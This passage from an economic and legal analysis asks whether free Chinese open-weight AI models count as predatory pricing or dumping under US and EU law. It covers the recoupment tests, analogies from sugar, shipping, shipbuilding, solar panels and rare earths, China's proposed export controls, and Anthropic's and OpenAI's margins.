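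The Supreme Court then became sceptical of predation claims. In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused a group of Japanese companies of conspiring for years to sell at a loss in the United States. Relying partly on McGee's work, the Court considered such schemes rare and rarely successful. It doubted that so many companies would share heavy losses for so long in the hope of an uncertain monopoly. The case is the closest precedent for a complaint about Chinese AI, since it also involved several foreign competitors, low-priced exports and alleged coordination.

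The current test comes from *Brooke Group* (1993). The cigarette maker Liggett had introduced cheap unbranded cigarettes, and its larger rival Brown & Williamson responded by selling its own below average variable cost for 18 months. Liggett gave in and raised its price. It still lost the case, because a plaintiff must prove two things:

1. The defendant's prices were below an appropriate measure of the defendant's own costs.
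2. The defendant had a dangerous probability of recoupment, meaning that it could later earn back its losses through higher prices.

Brown & Williamson had only 12 percent of the market, so it could have recouped its losses only if the other cigarette companies had raised prices too. The Court did not think a reasonable jury could find that likely. Bolton and colleagues counted 37 reported predation decisions in the six years after the ruling. Defendants won 34, and the other three ended in settlements.

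Bolton and colleagues argue that judges have relied on outdated economics. The study that courts cited most often found attempted predation in seven of 23 well-documented cases, while a later study found it in 27 of 40. Both studies left out disputes that settled or never reached court. Even if judges accepted the newer theories, a plaintiff would still need a plausible account of how the seller would recoup its losses, which is difficult when anyone can keep a copy of the free product.

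### European law

European law is easier on the plaintiff once a company is dominant, meaning that it can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. In *AKZO* (1991), a Dutch chemical group had cut prices to punish a small British rival that was expanding into its market. The European Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company's prices are presumed abusive if they are below average variable cost. Prices above that level but below average total cost, which includes fixed costs, are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

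In *France Télécom* (2009), the company's subsidiary Wanadoo had sold broadband below cost while the French market was growing quickly. The company argued that it could never have recovered its losses because competitors could enter easily, but the Court ruled that the Commission did not have to prove that recoupment was possible. This makes European law better suited to cases against a state-backed competitor that wants market share for its own sake. European competition rules have covered state-owned companies since the Treaty of Rome, as *When the state harms competition* explains. *Competition Law for State-Owned Enterprises* describes wide constitutional protection for such companies in the United States.

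Proving dominance would be difficult for anyone bringing such a case against a Chinese lab. According to Sinolytics, a consultancy, Chinese models now handle more than four times as many tokens as American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. But OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, and its figures exclude direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Chinese share is also divided among companies that compete fiercely with one another. A regulator would have to show that one of them was dominant, or that several acted as a single company.

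### The cost of a free download

A price of zero is about equal to the developer's marginal cost, because copying a model costs very little. A trillion parameters, compressed to four bits each, fill about 500 gigabytes. At an illustrative 2 cents per gigabyte, one download would cost $10, and the website that hosts the file, rather than the developer, often pays it.

An American appeals court rejected a similar claim in *Wallace, Daniel v. Int'l Business* (Easterbrook, 2006). Daniel Wallace wanted to sell an operating system and sued IBM, Red Hat and Novell because he could not compete with Linux, which was free. Easterbrook reasoned that supplying software to one more user costs nothing, so the efficient price for a copy is zero. He added that the Linux licence kept the software free forever, so monopoly prices could not follow. He also noted that free products had not driven out paid ones,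 since far more people used Microsoft Office than its free competitor.

This reasoning applies only partly to open-weight models. Volunteers donated much of the work of developing Linux, while a frontier model needs an expensive training run. The Linux licence also required anyone who distributed an improved version to keep it free. The MIT licence does not, and a developer can keep its next model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. Easterbrook did not have to consider a company that gives away one version to gain customers for a later, paid one.

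Before the current dispute, Bolton and colleagues identified a weakness in short-run cost tests for software. If another copy costs nothing to make, no price can be below cost, so the test can never identify predatory pricing. They would add a second measure, long-run average incremental cost, which includes the product's research, development and marketing. For a model that cost $200 million to train, this comes to $200 per copy if a million people download it and $20 if ten million do. The figure falls as downloads rise but never reaches zero, so a free model is always priced below cost on this measure.

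The result also depends on what counts as the product. If a court treated Moonshot's free weights, its token sales and any fees from hosts as one product, the average price would be above zero and might eventually cover the cost of training. Bolton and colleagues would also let a defendant justify a low price by showing that it expands the market through efficiencies such as network effects. Alibaba could make a good argument of this kind because it has a cloud business.

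### Hosted access below cost

Tokens differ from downloads because each one uses processor time and electricity. A developer that sells hosted access for less than this serving cost would fail even the short-run tests. Z.ai charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Sinolytics puts DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.28 and Claude Opus 4.8 at $25, about 89 times as much. These prices do not show that Z.ai or DeepSeek sells below cost, because a cost test compares a seller's price with its own cost, not with a rival's price. V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 also differ greatly in size and ability.

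The gross margins of Zhipu and MiniMax, and the outside estimate for DeepSeek, suggest that Chinese developers usually cover their serving costs. These are company-wide averages, so an individual model could still sell at a loss. Open weights make it possible to check individual models, because independent hosts can serve them too. If those hosts buy processors at market prices, charge about the same as the developer and stay in business, the developer's price is probably above its serving cost.

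Free hosted access is the clearest exception, since the provider charges nothing but still pays to run the model. Sinolytics reports that free tiers for Hy3, from the Chinese company Tencent, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia, increased weekly token volume by about 150 percent. Software companies have long used free trials to win customers, and a short promotion is unlikely to drive out a large rival. A free service that continued for years at high volume would be more suspicious.

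MiniMax's prices are above its variable cost but, once research is included, well below its total cost. In Europe this would put them in the middle range of the *AKZO* test, where a dominant company breaks the law only if it plans to eliminate a competitor. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* describes the models as loss leaders for their parent companies' cloud platforms, but a company that loses money on one product to sell another can profit without eliminating anyone.

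### Is an open release dumping?

Burns compares the release of free Chinese models to product dumping and says that for information goods "the effect is permanent". That would help the defendant in an American predation case, because a permanently low price leaves no period in which to recoup the losses. In *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy*, Jamison (2025) sees DeepSeek's R1 as ordinary creative destruction and as proof that barriers to entry in AI are temporary. If he is right, new competitors would also appear whenever a Chinese company that had won the market tried to raise its prices.

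Trade law, by contrast, protects domestic producers through anti-dumping rules, which deal with exports sold at unfairly low prices, and anti-subsidy rules, which deal with foreign government support. Neither set of rules requires proof that the exporter could ever become a monopolist.

| | US predation law | EU predation law | Anti-dumping law | Anti-subsidy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Below a measure of the seller's cost | Below variable cost, or below total cost with a plan to eliminate a rival | Below the home price or an estimate of cost | No price test; a subsidy must benefit the exporter |
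| Market power | Monopoly, or a dangerous probability of one | Dominance | Not required | Not required |
| Recoupment | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Harm | To competition | To competition | Material injury to domestic producers | Material injury to domestic producers |
| Usual remedy | Damages or an injunction | Fine and an order to stop | Import duty | Import duty |

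An AI model is probably not an imported good under anti-dumping law. The American statute covers foreign merchandise, and world trade rules cover products, which in practice means goods that pass through customs. Model weights arrive as a file, which an American user may download from an American server. In *ClearCorrect* (2015), a federal appeals court decided that digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan were not "articles" under a different import law, because the word meant material things. That ruling does not settle what the anti-dumping statute means, but judges might read it the same way. Hosted access fits the statute even less well because it is a service.

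The simplest way for officials to test whether an export is sold at an unfairly low price is to compare its price with the price at home. Chinese weights are free in both places, so there is no difference. However, American officials do not regard China as a market economy, so they usually estimate the cost of production instead of using Chinese home prices. For a model, they would have to divide the cost of training by the number of copies, which nobody can count. The American law also refers to merchandise that is sold or likely to be sold, and a free download is arguably not a sale.

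**Have domestic producers suffered material injury?** A complaint about AI could most plausibly satisfy this element. The American labs would have to show lost sales, lower prices or weaker profits, but not that any of them might close. They would also have to separate the effect of Chinese releases from the effect of other cheap models, including Amazon's Ergo and Mistral's Large 4. The savings of American companies that use Kimi would carry little weight, because the injury test concerns producers.

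A duty is normally a percentage of the import's price, so the duty on a free model would be zero. Officials could instead charge a fixed sum per copy, but users can make further copies without importing anything. WTO members also agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions and renewed that promise many times.

An anti-subsidy case would avoid the problem of a zero price but not the other difficulties. Officials would need to find a financial contribution from a government or public body that benefits particular companies or industries. Computing vouchers could qualify, and so could a state fund that bought shares on terms no private investor would accept. Under WTO rules, officials must generally drop a case if the subsidy is worth less than 1 percent of the product's value. Zhipu's total "other income" in 2025 was about 2 percent of its revenue, so even modest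 grants might exceed this threshold, although some of that income was probably interest. But the remedy is again a duty on imported goods, and WTO members have never agreed on a similar remedy for services.

The European Union's Foreign Subsidies Regulation fits hosted access better. Since 2023 it has allowed the Commission to investigate companies that operate in Europe with help from foreign governments, whether they sell goods or services. The Commission must show that a subsidy distorts the European market, but it does not have to prove dominance, recoupment or a price below cost. It can then weigh the harm against any benefits. The regulation treats subsidies of up to €4 million over three years as unlikely to cause a distortion. MiniMax's visible grants of $2.3 million would probably fall below that threshold. But if computing vouchers covered even a twentieth of its 2025 research spending,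 excluding staff and depreciation, they would be worth almost $10 million. The Commission could order a company to change its conduct in Europe or repay the subsidy, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

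## Can the cost of giving models away be recovered later?

American law treats low prices as predatory only if the company can recoup its losses later. European law has no such requirement, but whether a company can recoup its losses matters economically in both places. If free models can never pay for themselves, private investors will eventually stop funding them, leaving only backers with other motives. If they can, today's low prices may be part of a plan to recover the losses later at the expense of the customers who now benefit.

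### The recoupment condition

Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, because today's money could earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $1.10 next year is worth $1 now. A period of losses therefore pays off only if:

**chance of success × discounted later gains > discounted losses**

"Gains" here means profit above what the company would have earned without the low-price period.

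Suppose a lab loses $1 billion a year for three years and hopes to profit for the next five. At a 10 percent discount rate, the losses are worth $2.49 billion today, and a gain of $1 a year in years four to eight is worth $2.85. To break even, the lab needs to gain about $0.87 billion a year (2.49 divided by 2.85) if success is certain. If the chance of success is only 30 percent, it needs $2.9 billion a year.

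Five years is a long time to stay ahead in AI, given that Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that Chinese developers now match American models after roughly six months. The gains may also go to other companies, since higher prices help every surviving seller, including those that never took part in the price war. Brown & Williamson, with 12 percent of the cigarette market, had this problem. The table shows how much the required gain changes.

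| Situation | Yearly gain needed if certain | Yearly gain needed at a 30 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gains last five years | $0.87 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Gains last two years | $1.9 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Gains last one year | $3.6 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Gains last five years, but five sellers share them equally | $4.4 billion for all five together | $14.6 billion for all five together |

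These sums are large for the companies. MiniMax had revenue of $117 million in the first half of 2026. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, its current rate of income extended over a year, passed $100 million in early March, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Moonshot has grown since then, but the condition is about extra profit, which is much harder to obtain than revenue.

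### Sugar, shipping and shipbuilding

Few studies have measured whether predation paid, because companies rarely publish their costs. American sugar refining around 1900 is an exception, because a pound of refined sugar took about 1.075 pounds of raw sugar and both prices were public. In *Predation and Its Rate of Return*, Genesove and Mullin (2006) used these figures to compare the price of refined sugar with the marginal cost of making it. The American Sugar Refining Company, known as the Sugar Trust, fought price wars after rivals opened new refineries. Genesove and Mullin found evidence of predation, including prices below marginal cost, and argued that the trust used it only when the fight cost it relatively little.

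The trust's reward came through takeovers. In 1892 it bought four Philadelphia refiners, one of which had recently fought it on price, and gained control of nearly all American refining. But high prices attracted new rivals, and by 1898 the trust was in another price war.

In *Entry and Predation*, Scott Morton (1997) studied British shipping cartels between 1879 and 1929. The members of a cartel agreed on freight rates for a route, and when a new shipping line appeared, they either let it join or cut their rates to drive it away. Scott Morton found that cartels tended to fight weaker newcomers, such as those with little money or experience. American labs are richer than their Chinese rivals, so this precedent fits poorly with the worry that they will be driven out.

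Chinese shipbuilding is a closer match because the state paid. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur used data on shipyards worldwide to model the industry with and without Chinese subsidies. They estimated that China spent about $91 billion on support between 2006 and 2013, and that this raised its share of the world market by more than 40 percent but added only about $16 billion to its shipyards' lifetime profits, or about 18 cents per dollar of subsidy. The money drew in too many small yards, left capacity idle and lowered ship prices everywhere, so foreign shipowners received part of the benefit.

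China's shipbuilding policy cost far more than it earned back in profit. Barwick and colleagues thought that production and investment subsidies could be justified if China valued market share itself, but that subsidies for new entrants were wasteful.

### Solar panels and rare earths

The solar panel industry followed a similar course. Chinese companies won most of the market, but overcapacity then turned profits into losses. Longi, one of the largest producers, reported a net profit of RMB 14.8 billion for 2022 and a net loss of RMB 8.6 billion for 2024. Longi could not raise its prices despite China's dominance, because its main competitors were other Chinese companies with the same advantages. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu face the same kind of competition today.

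China never restricted exports of the panels themselves. Kotasthane and colleagues explain that China gained from panels only by selling them around the world, so a restriction would have let others take the market. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controls on 12 solar technologies, but these cover production methods. The commerce ministry told reporters that products made with the listed technologies would not be controlled.

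Rare earths show how a country can benefit from dominating a market without making high profits. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later, China announced controls on some rare earth items made by foreign companies outside China, as Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the rule raised fears of global supply disruptions, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML prepared for its effects.

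China suspended several of its October controls on November 7, after talks between Chinese and US trade teams, according to Chambers Global Practice Guides' *International Trade* (2026). The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, a concession China obtained without any mining company having to recoup a loss.

Using such leverage can weaken it. After China cut its rare earth export quotas in 2010, prices rose sharply, then fell as buyers found ways to use less and mines opened elsewhere.

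A supplier of open-weight AI models has less immediate leverage over its users than a supplier of rare earths. A magnet factory needs new material every month, so a supplier can hurt it quickly by cutting off shipments, whereas a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 needs nothing more from Moonshot until it wants a better model.

### Why later charges are hard to impose

A developer that has published its weights cannot take them back. Cheung and Wang point out that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where the files went. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from the point that a developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. The developer can put a stricter licence on its next model, but that does little about copies people already hold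 under the old licence.

The last free version therefore limits the price of its successor. A customer will pay no more for a new model than:

**cost of running the old model + extra value of the new one**

Suppose a company can do a task with last year's free model for $1 in processor time, and a new model's better answer is worth $2 more to the company. The new model's developer can charge at most $3 for the task. If another lab then gives away an equally good model, the price falls to roughly the cost of running that lab's model.

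The limit matters less where the old model fails altogether. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell far behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon's very long tasks, so free weights are little help to a customer who needs such work. Old models also fall behind as customers expect AI to do harder work. If everyone stopped publishing strong models, a developer could gradually regain some power over prices.

Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, takes that possibility seriously. He compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which hold down the price of older medicines and push companies to earn their money from new ones. If the American labs raised prices fivefold overnight, he expects a huge number of customers would switch to open weights. The same threat would limit what a Chinese lab could charge, but only while someone keeps releasing new open-weight models. Alderson imagines a market with three Western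 labs and a handful of Chinese ones, or a Chinese government that merges its developers into one or two, as it did with train manufacturers.

Raising prices later would require cooperation from companies outside China too. Amazon and Mistral published strong models in the autumn of 2026, and neither has any reason to help Moonshot charge more, since they would probably welcome the customers it lost.

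Switching is easiest for customers who use a model through an API. Those who train the weights further for their own work would have to repeat some of that training on a new base model. Thomson Reuters built a document-review model on Alibaba's Qwen to do tasks that had previously run on Claude, and the legal software company Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3, according to Fortune. However, Thomson Reuters's training ties it to weights it already has, and Alibaba cannot raise their price. Alibaba could charge only for an upgrade, and Thomson Reuters could wait or choose another supplier.

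### Signs that developers have begun to charge

In their joint report of November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on China said that "the monetization phase has begun". As signs of this, the chairmen's foreword cites new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing's reported consideration of limits on foreign access to its best models. The chairmen conclude that depending on a model can become costly even if it was cheap to adopt.

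Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the terms for two of its models. The licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, only required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display a credit. A year later, the K3 licence introduced the commercial agreement for hosts, with a revenue threshold so low that almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it, according to the newsletter Interconnected.

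Other developers have moved in the same direction. According to the developer site BestHub, the licence for MiniMax's M2.7 restricts commercial use but leaves personal coding and non-profit research free. BestHub says this is because large Chinese cloud companies had begun to sell cheap coding subscriptions based on open models, undercutting the developers who had paid to train them. If that is right, the companies that released free weights were among the first to be harmed by them.

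Hosts do not seem to be undercutting Moonshot in the same way. Willison listed seven companies that offered K3, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Any fee owed to Moonshot leaves a host less room to cut prices, although hosts may simply have copied Moonshot's price while demand was high.

Moonshot's income from these fees is still uncertain. A deal with Microsoft, Amazon or Google could be the first big revenue-sharing agreement between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud provider, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. Outlook Business reported that when the talks became public in August, the parties had not settled how to divide the revenue, who would have access to data or how Moonshot could check the number of tokens sold. At the 30 percent share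 Moonshot wanted, hosts would have to sell about $670 million of access for Moonshot to recover a training cost of $200 million.

Fees like these are not by themselves evidence of predation, because Moonshot can collect them while Anthropic and OpenAI prosper. They would be predatory recoupment only if Moonshot could charge more because it had weakened its rivals, and nobody has shown that it can. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, described his company's reasoning as "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it", which a company could do without driving anyone out of the market.

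Investors also see a risk in charging for models. Goldman Sachs suggested in the summer that Chinese labs might introduce "paid weights". The Next Web's *China’s free AI models may not stay free, Goldman says* argued in response that developers could keep running the last free release, and that rivals whose models stayed free would gain customers.

**Prices have moved in both directions.** Zhipu raised its prices in early 2026 because it was short of computing power, which would push up the price of any popular service. DeepSeek had offered a 75 percent discount on its V4 Pro model until May 31, 2026, and then made the lower price permanent. The highest rate on its price list fell from $3.48 to $0.87 per million tokens, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*.

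When DeepSeek launched V4, it blamed a shortage of high-end computing power for the Pro version's price, which was up to 12 times that of the smaller Flash version. After DeepSeek cut Pro's price, its output tokens cost about three times as much as Flash's. DeepSeek did not confirm whether a better supply of Huawei chips had made the cut possible, according to Digital Pakistan's summary of a Reuters report. The supply of computing power would explain both companies' decisions better than a shared plan to raise prices.

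**Some developers hold back their best models.** Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Cheung and Wang note that it had earlier sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API, and that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish weights in full and managers who cared more about API revenue. Zhipu's flagship was closed in 2024, but the company switched to open models after the success of DeepSeek's R1. Li said that Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there would not accept an API from a Chinese company. A lab with that problem cannot easily close its models later, even if it wants the revenue.

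**Alibaba earns money from free models through its cloud.** Its AI-related cloud revenue more than doubled year on year in the September 2025 quarter, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. This gives Alibaba a plausible way to recover its costs that doesn't depend on higher model prices or weaker American labs. But the growth figure covers all of Alibaba's AI customers, so the share from free Qwen models is unknown.

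The evidence supports a narrower claim than the committees' finding. Chinese developers have started to charge large hosts and to reserve some models for paying customers. They have not shown that they can raise prices for the many users who run the weights themselves, and DeepSeek's prices are still falling.

### China's proposed export controls

Beijing could help its developers charge for their models by stopping foreigners from downloading new weights. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) summarizes Reuters reporting that commerce ministry officials met leading technology companies in July 2026 to discuss limits on foreign access to both open and closed models. Two weeks later the Financial Times described one version of the idea, in which foreign users could no longer download the most advanced weights but could still use the models online, according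 to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Developers could then charge for every token, and American hosts could no longer compete with them to serve new models.

The proposal that followed was much milder. On October 16 the government published draft controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would exempt access through APIs, websites and apps, as well as technology that developers had already made public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). For new open releases, developers would receive an automatic licence and could usually export as soon as they had reported the release, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation.

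The draft's stricter rules would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI systems that write and alter malicious code, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). These bans fit the ministry's stated concern with security better than they fit a plan to increase revenue.

Temporary rules took effect immediately, and exporters of the listed technologies had to register before exporting. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by October 22. The account added that companies could continue to do business "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).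 Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weights became public in October (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026), and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Even with automatic licences, officials could later decide to review applications one by one. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, although it is not doing so. This power would apply only to future models, so its value depends on how much foreigners want them.

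### Three thresholds for restriction

In an August 2026 paper, Kotasthane and colleagues at the Takshashila Institution in India try to predict when China would use such a power. They identify three thresholds that would have to be crossed, roughly in order, before restriction made sense for Beijing.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic consolidation | Hundreds of Chinese developers shrink to between five and eight large ones, which Beijing can coordinate | Under way |
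| Ecosystem lock-in | Foreign developers depend so heavily on Chinese cloud services that leaving is expensive | Early; needs another 12 to 18 months |
| Commoditization saturation | American labs have lost much of their power over prices, and open models from elsewhere would keep prices low without China | Not reached; the most uncertain |

By their dates, the second threshold falls between August 2027 and February 2028, and they expect gradual restrictions to begin in late 2028. China might publish weights six months after a model becomes available through an API, require foreign users to buy a licence for the largest models, or leave out the components that let a model use tools. It might also give better access to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. The October draft already includes a promise of easier exports to members.

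The effect of a restriction would depend on what Kotasthane and colleagues call the compensation delay, the time that developers elsewhere need to supply replacements. If the delay were only a few months, China would lose users and gain little influence. A delay of 12 to 18 months would give Beijing real bargaining power, especially over developing countries that had built systems on Chinese models.

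This creates a problem for the forecast, because the third threshold requires strong open models from outside China, and those models would also make the compensation delay short. By the time China could stop publishing without relieving the pressure on American labs, foreign users would have good alternatives, so a restriction would bring Beijing little money or leverage. If China restricted access earlier, while alternatives were weak, it would have more leverage over users but would relieve some of the pressure on American labs.

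The second threshold also has a weakness, because lock-in requires customers to depend on Chinese cloud services, and many foreign users run Chinese models on American hosts or on their own machines. One popular platform has more than 200,000 models based on Qwen, but Kotasthane and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the same as lock-in among large companies.

The first threshold seems the most useful for raising prices, because a few companies can coordinate more easily than hundreds. But solar manufacturers lost heavily for years without agreeing to end their price war, and the Chinese AI companies likely to survive include some with very different interests. Alibaba can profit from cheap models through its cloud business, while Moonshot needs to be paid for the models themselves.

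The paper gives no probability for late 2028 and bases the date on a judgement of how fast each threshold is approaching. The October draft makes most open releases almost automatic, so it is not proof that restriction has arrived two years early.

### Gains other than money

A state may be satisfied with gains that never appear in a company's accounts. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their processors to a published model without waiting for its developer. They let Chinese banks, ministries and the military run strong models offline, outside a foreign supplier's control.

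In principle, the recoupment condition can include such gains. The lab that loses $1 billion a year for three years needs a guaranteed gain of $0.87 billion a year afterwards. If it expects only $0.3 billion a year in extra profit, the releases could still be worthwhile for China as a whole if Beijing valued the influence at $0.57 billion a year or more. But no one can observe this value, and an analyst who may choose any figure for prestige can make every loss, including the shipbuilding subsidies, look like a good investment.

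A useful test for predation is whether the gain from a subsidy depends on weaker rivals. China gains prestige as soon as a model is released, and its chipmakers benefit from published weights even if OpenAI does well. These gains are reasons to subsidize a model, but they do not make the subsidy predatory. Political leverage does depend on weaker rivals, because a threat to withhold the next model works only on countries that have no good alternative. If China used free models to remove those alternatives and then demanded concessions, it would have recouped its losses, but courts applying American predation law would probably miss this because they look for higher prices.

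Any diplomatic influence would also benefit the state, while Moonshot's shareholders pay for most of the company's losses. Private investors would accept this only if they expected profits of their own or if the state compensated them, for example through cheap capital or contracts. The state's indirect 18 percent stake in Moonshot gives it some reason to compensate them, but other owners hold the remaining 82 percent.

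## Have free models cut the profit margins of frontier labs?

Chinese models gained customers quickly in 2026, and the closed labs cut some of their prices. But the closed labs' accounts show little sign so far that free models have made them less profitable. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when Chinese models were spreading fast. OpenAI still loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, but it was already spending more on research than it earned from customers.

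### How a price cut reaches the margin

Suppose a lab has revenue of $100 and spends $50 on serving customers, a gross margin of 50 percent. If it cuts prices by 20 percent and sells the same volume, it takes in $80, still spends $50 and keeps $30, so its gross margin falls to 37.5 percent. To earn $50 of gross profit again, the lab would have to sell 67 percent more.

The damage grows faster than the price cut, but lower serving costs can undo much of it:

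| Price cut | Gross margin at the same volume | Extra volume needed to restore gross profit | Extra volume needed if serving also becomes 20 percent cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 44 percent | 25 percent | None |
| 20 percent | 37.5 percent | 67 percent | 25 percent |
| 40 percent | 17 percent | 400 percent | 150 percent |

Anthropic has made a mid-sized price cut. In May 2026, its Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to the Miami Herald's *Deepseek hits OpenAI, Anthropic where it hurts*. The newer Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches technology companies. The effect on Anthropic's margin depends on how much cheaper Opus 5.5 is to run than Opus 4.7.

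### The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026 through its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). Anthropic had projected $559 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and made $974 million. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing on expensive short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

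OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from leaks. For 2025, *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) summarizes audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. For 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's report on investor documents.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
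| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13 percent | Public filing |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 19 percent | Public filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15 percent | Public filing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | Not available | Leaked accounts |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | About $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion, adjusted | −150 percent | Leaked investor documents |
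| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion, adjusted | −109 percent | Leaked investor documents |

The adjusted figures leave out pay in shares, which cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's also leave out non-cash donations. Some of OpenAI's other numbers have proved unreliable. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), the company reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

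**Gross margins are harder to establish.** Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 percent in the third. Sacra points out that this spending covers more than serving customers, so if computing were the only direct cost of serving them, Anthropic's gross margin in the third quarter would have been at least 42 percent. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous web page, repeats a leaked figure of 40 percent, apparently for 2025, but that figure deserves little weight.

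OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was probably about 43 percent. 杨 reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion towards its cost of revenue, the direct cost of what it sold. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts that payment at about 81 percent of the total cost of revenue, or roughly $7.5 billion in all. Even if serving customers had cost nothing, OpenAI would have made an operating loss of more than $13 billion. It spent $19.2 billion on research and development alone, so price competition cannot be the main reason for its losses.

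Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, Anthropic's adjusted margin would have been about 18 percent instead of 15.

Anthropic blamed the lower margin mainly on short-term computing, which is plausible. If that capacity cost even 14 percent more than capacity under long contracts, the extra expense exceeded $600 million. Other costs grew more slowly than revenue, which offset part of the damage from both causes. Although the margin fell, adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, so Anthropic had more money to spend.

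Investors have not been scared off either. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors had been more cautious before the sale. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reported that some were considering a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. 吕 attributed this to falling technology shares, more expensive financing and doubts about the return on computing, and did not mention free models.

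### Current prices

Closed models are not always more expensive than open ones. The table gives list prices reported between May and November 2026.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $20 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | $0.50 |
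| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | $0.28 |

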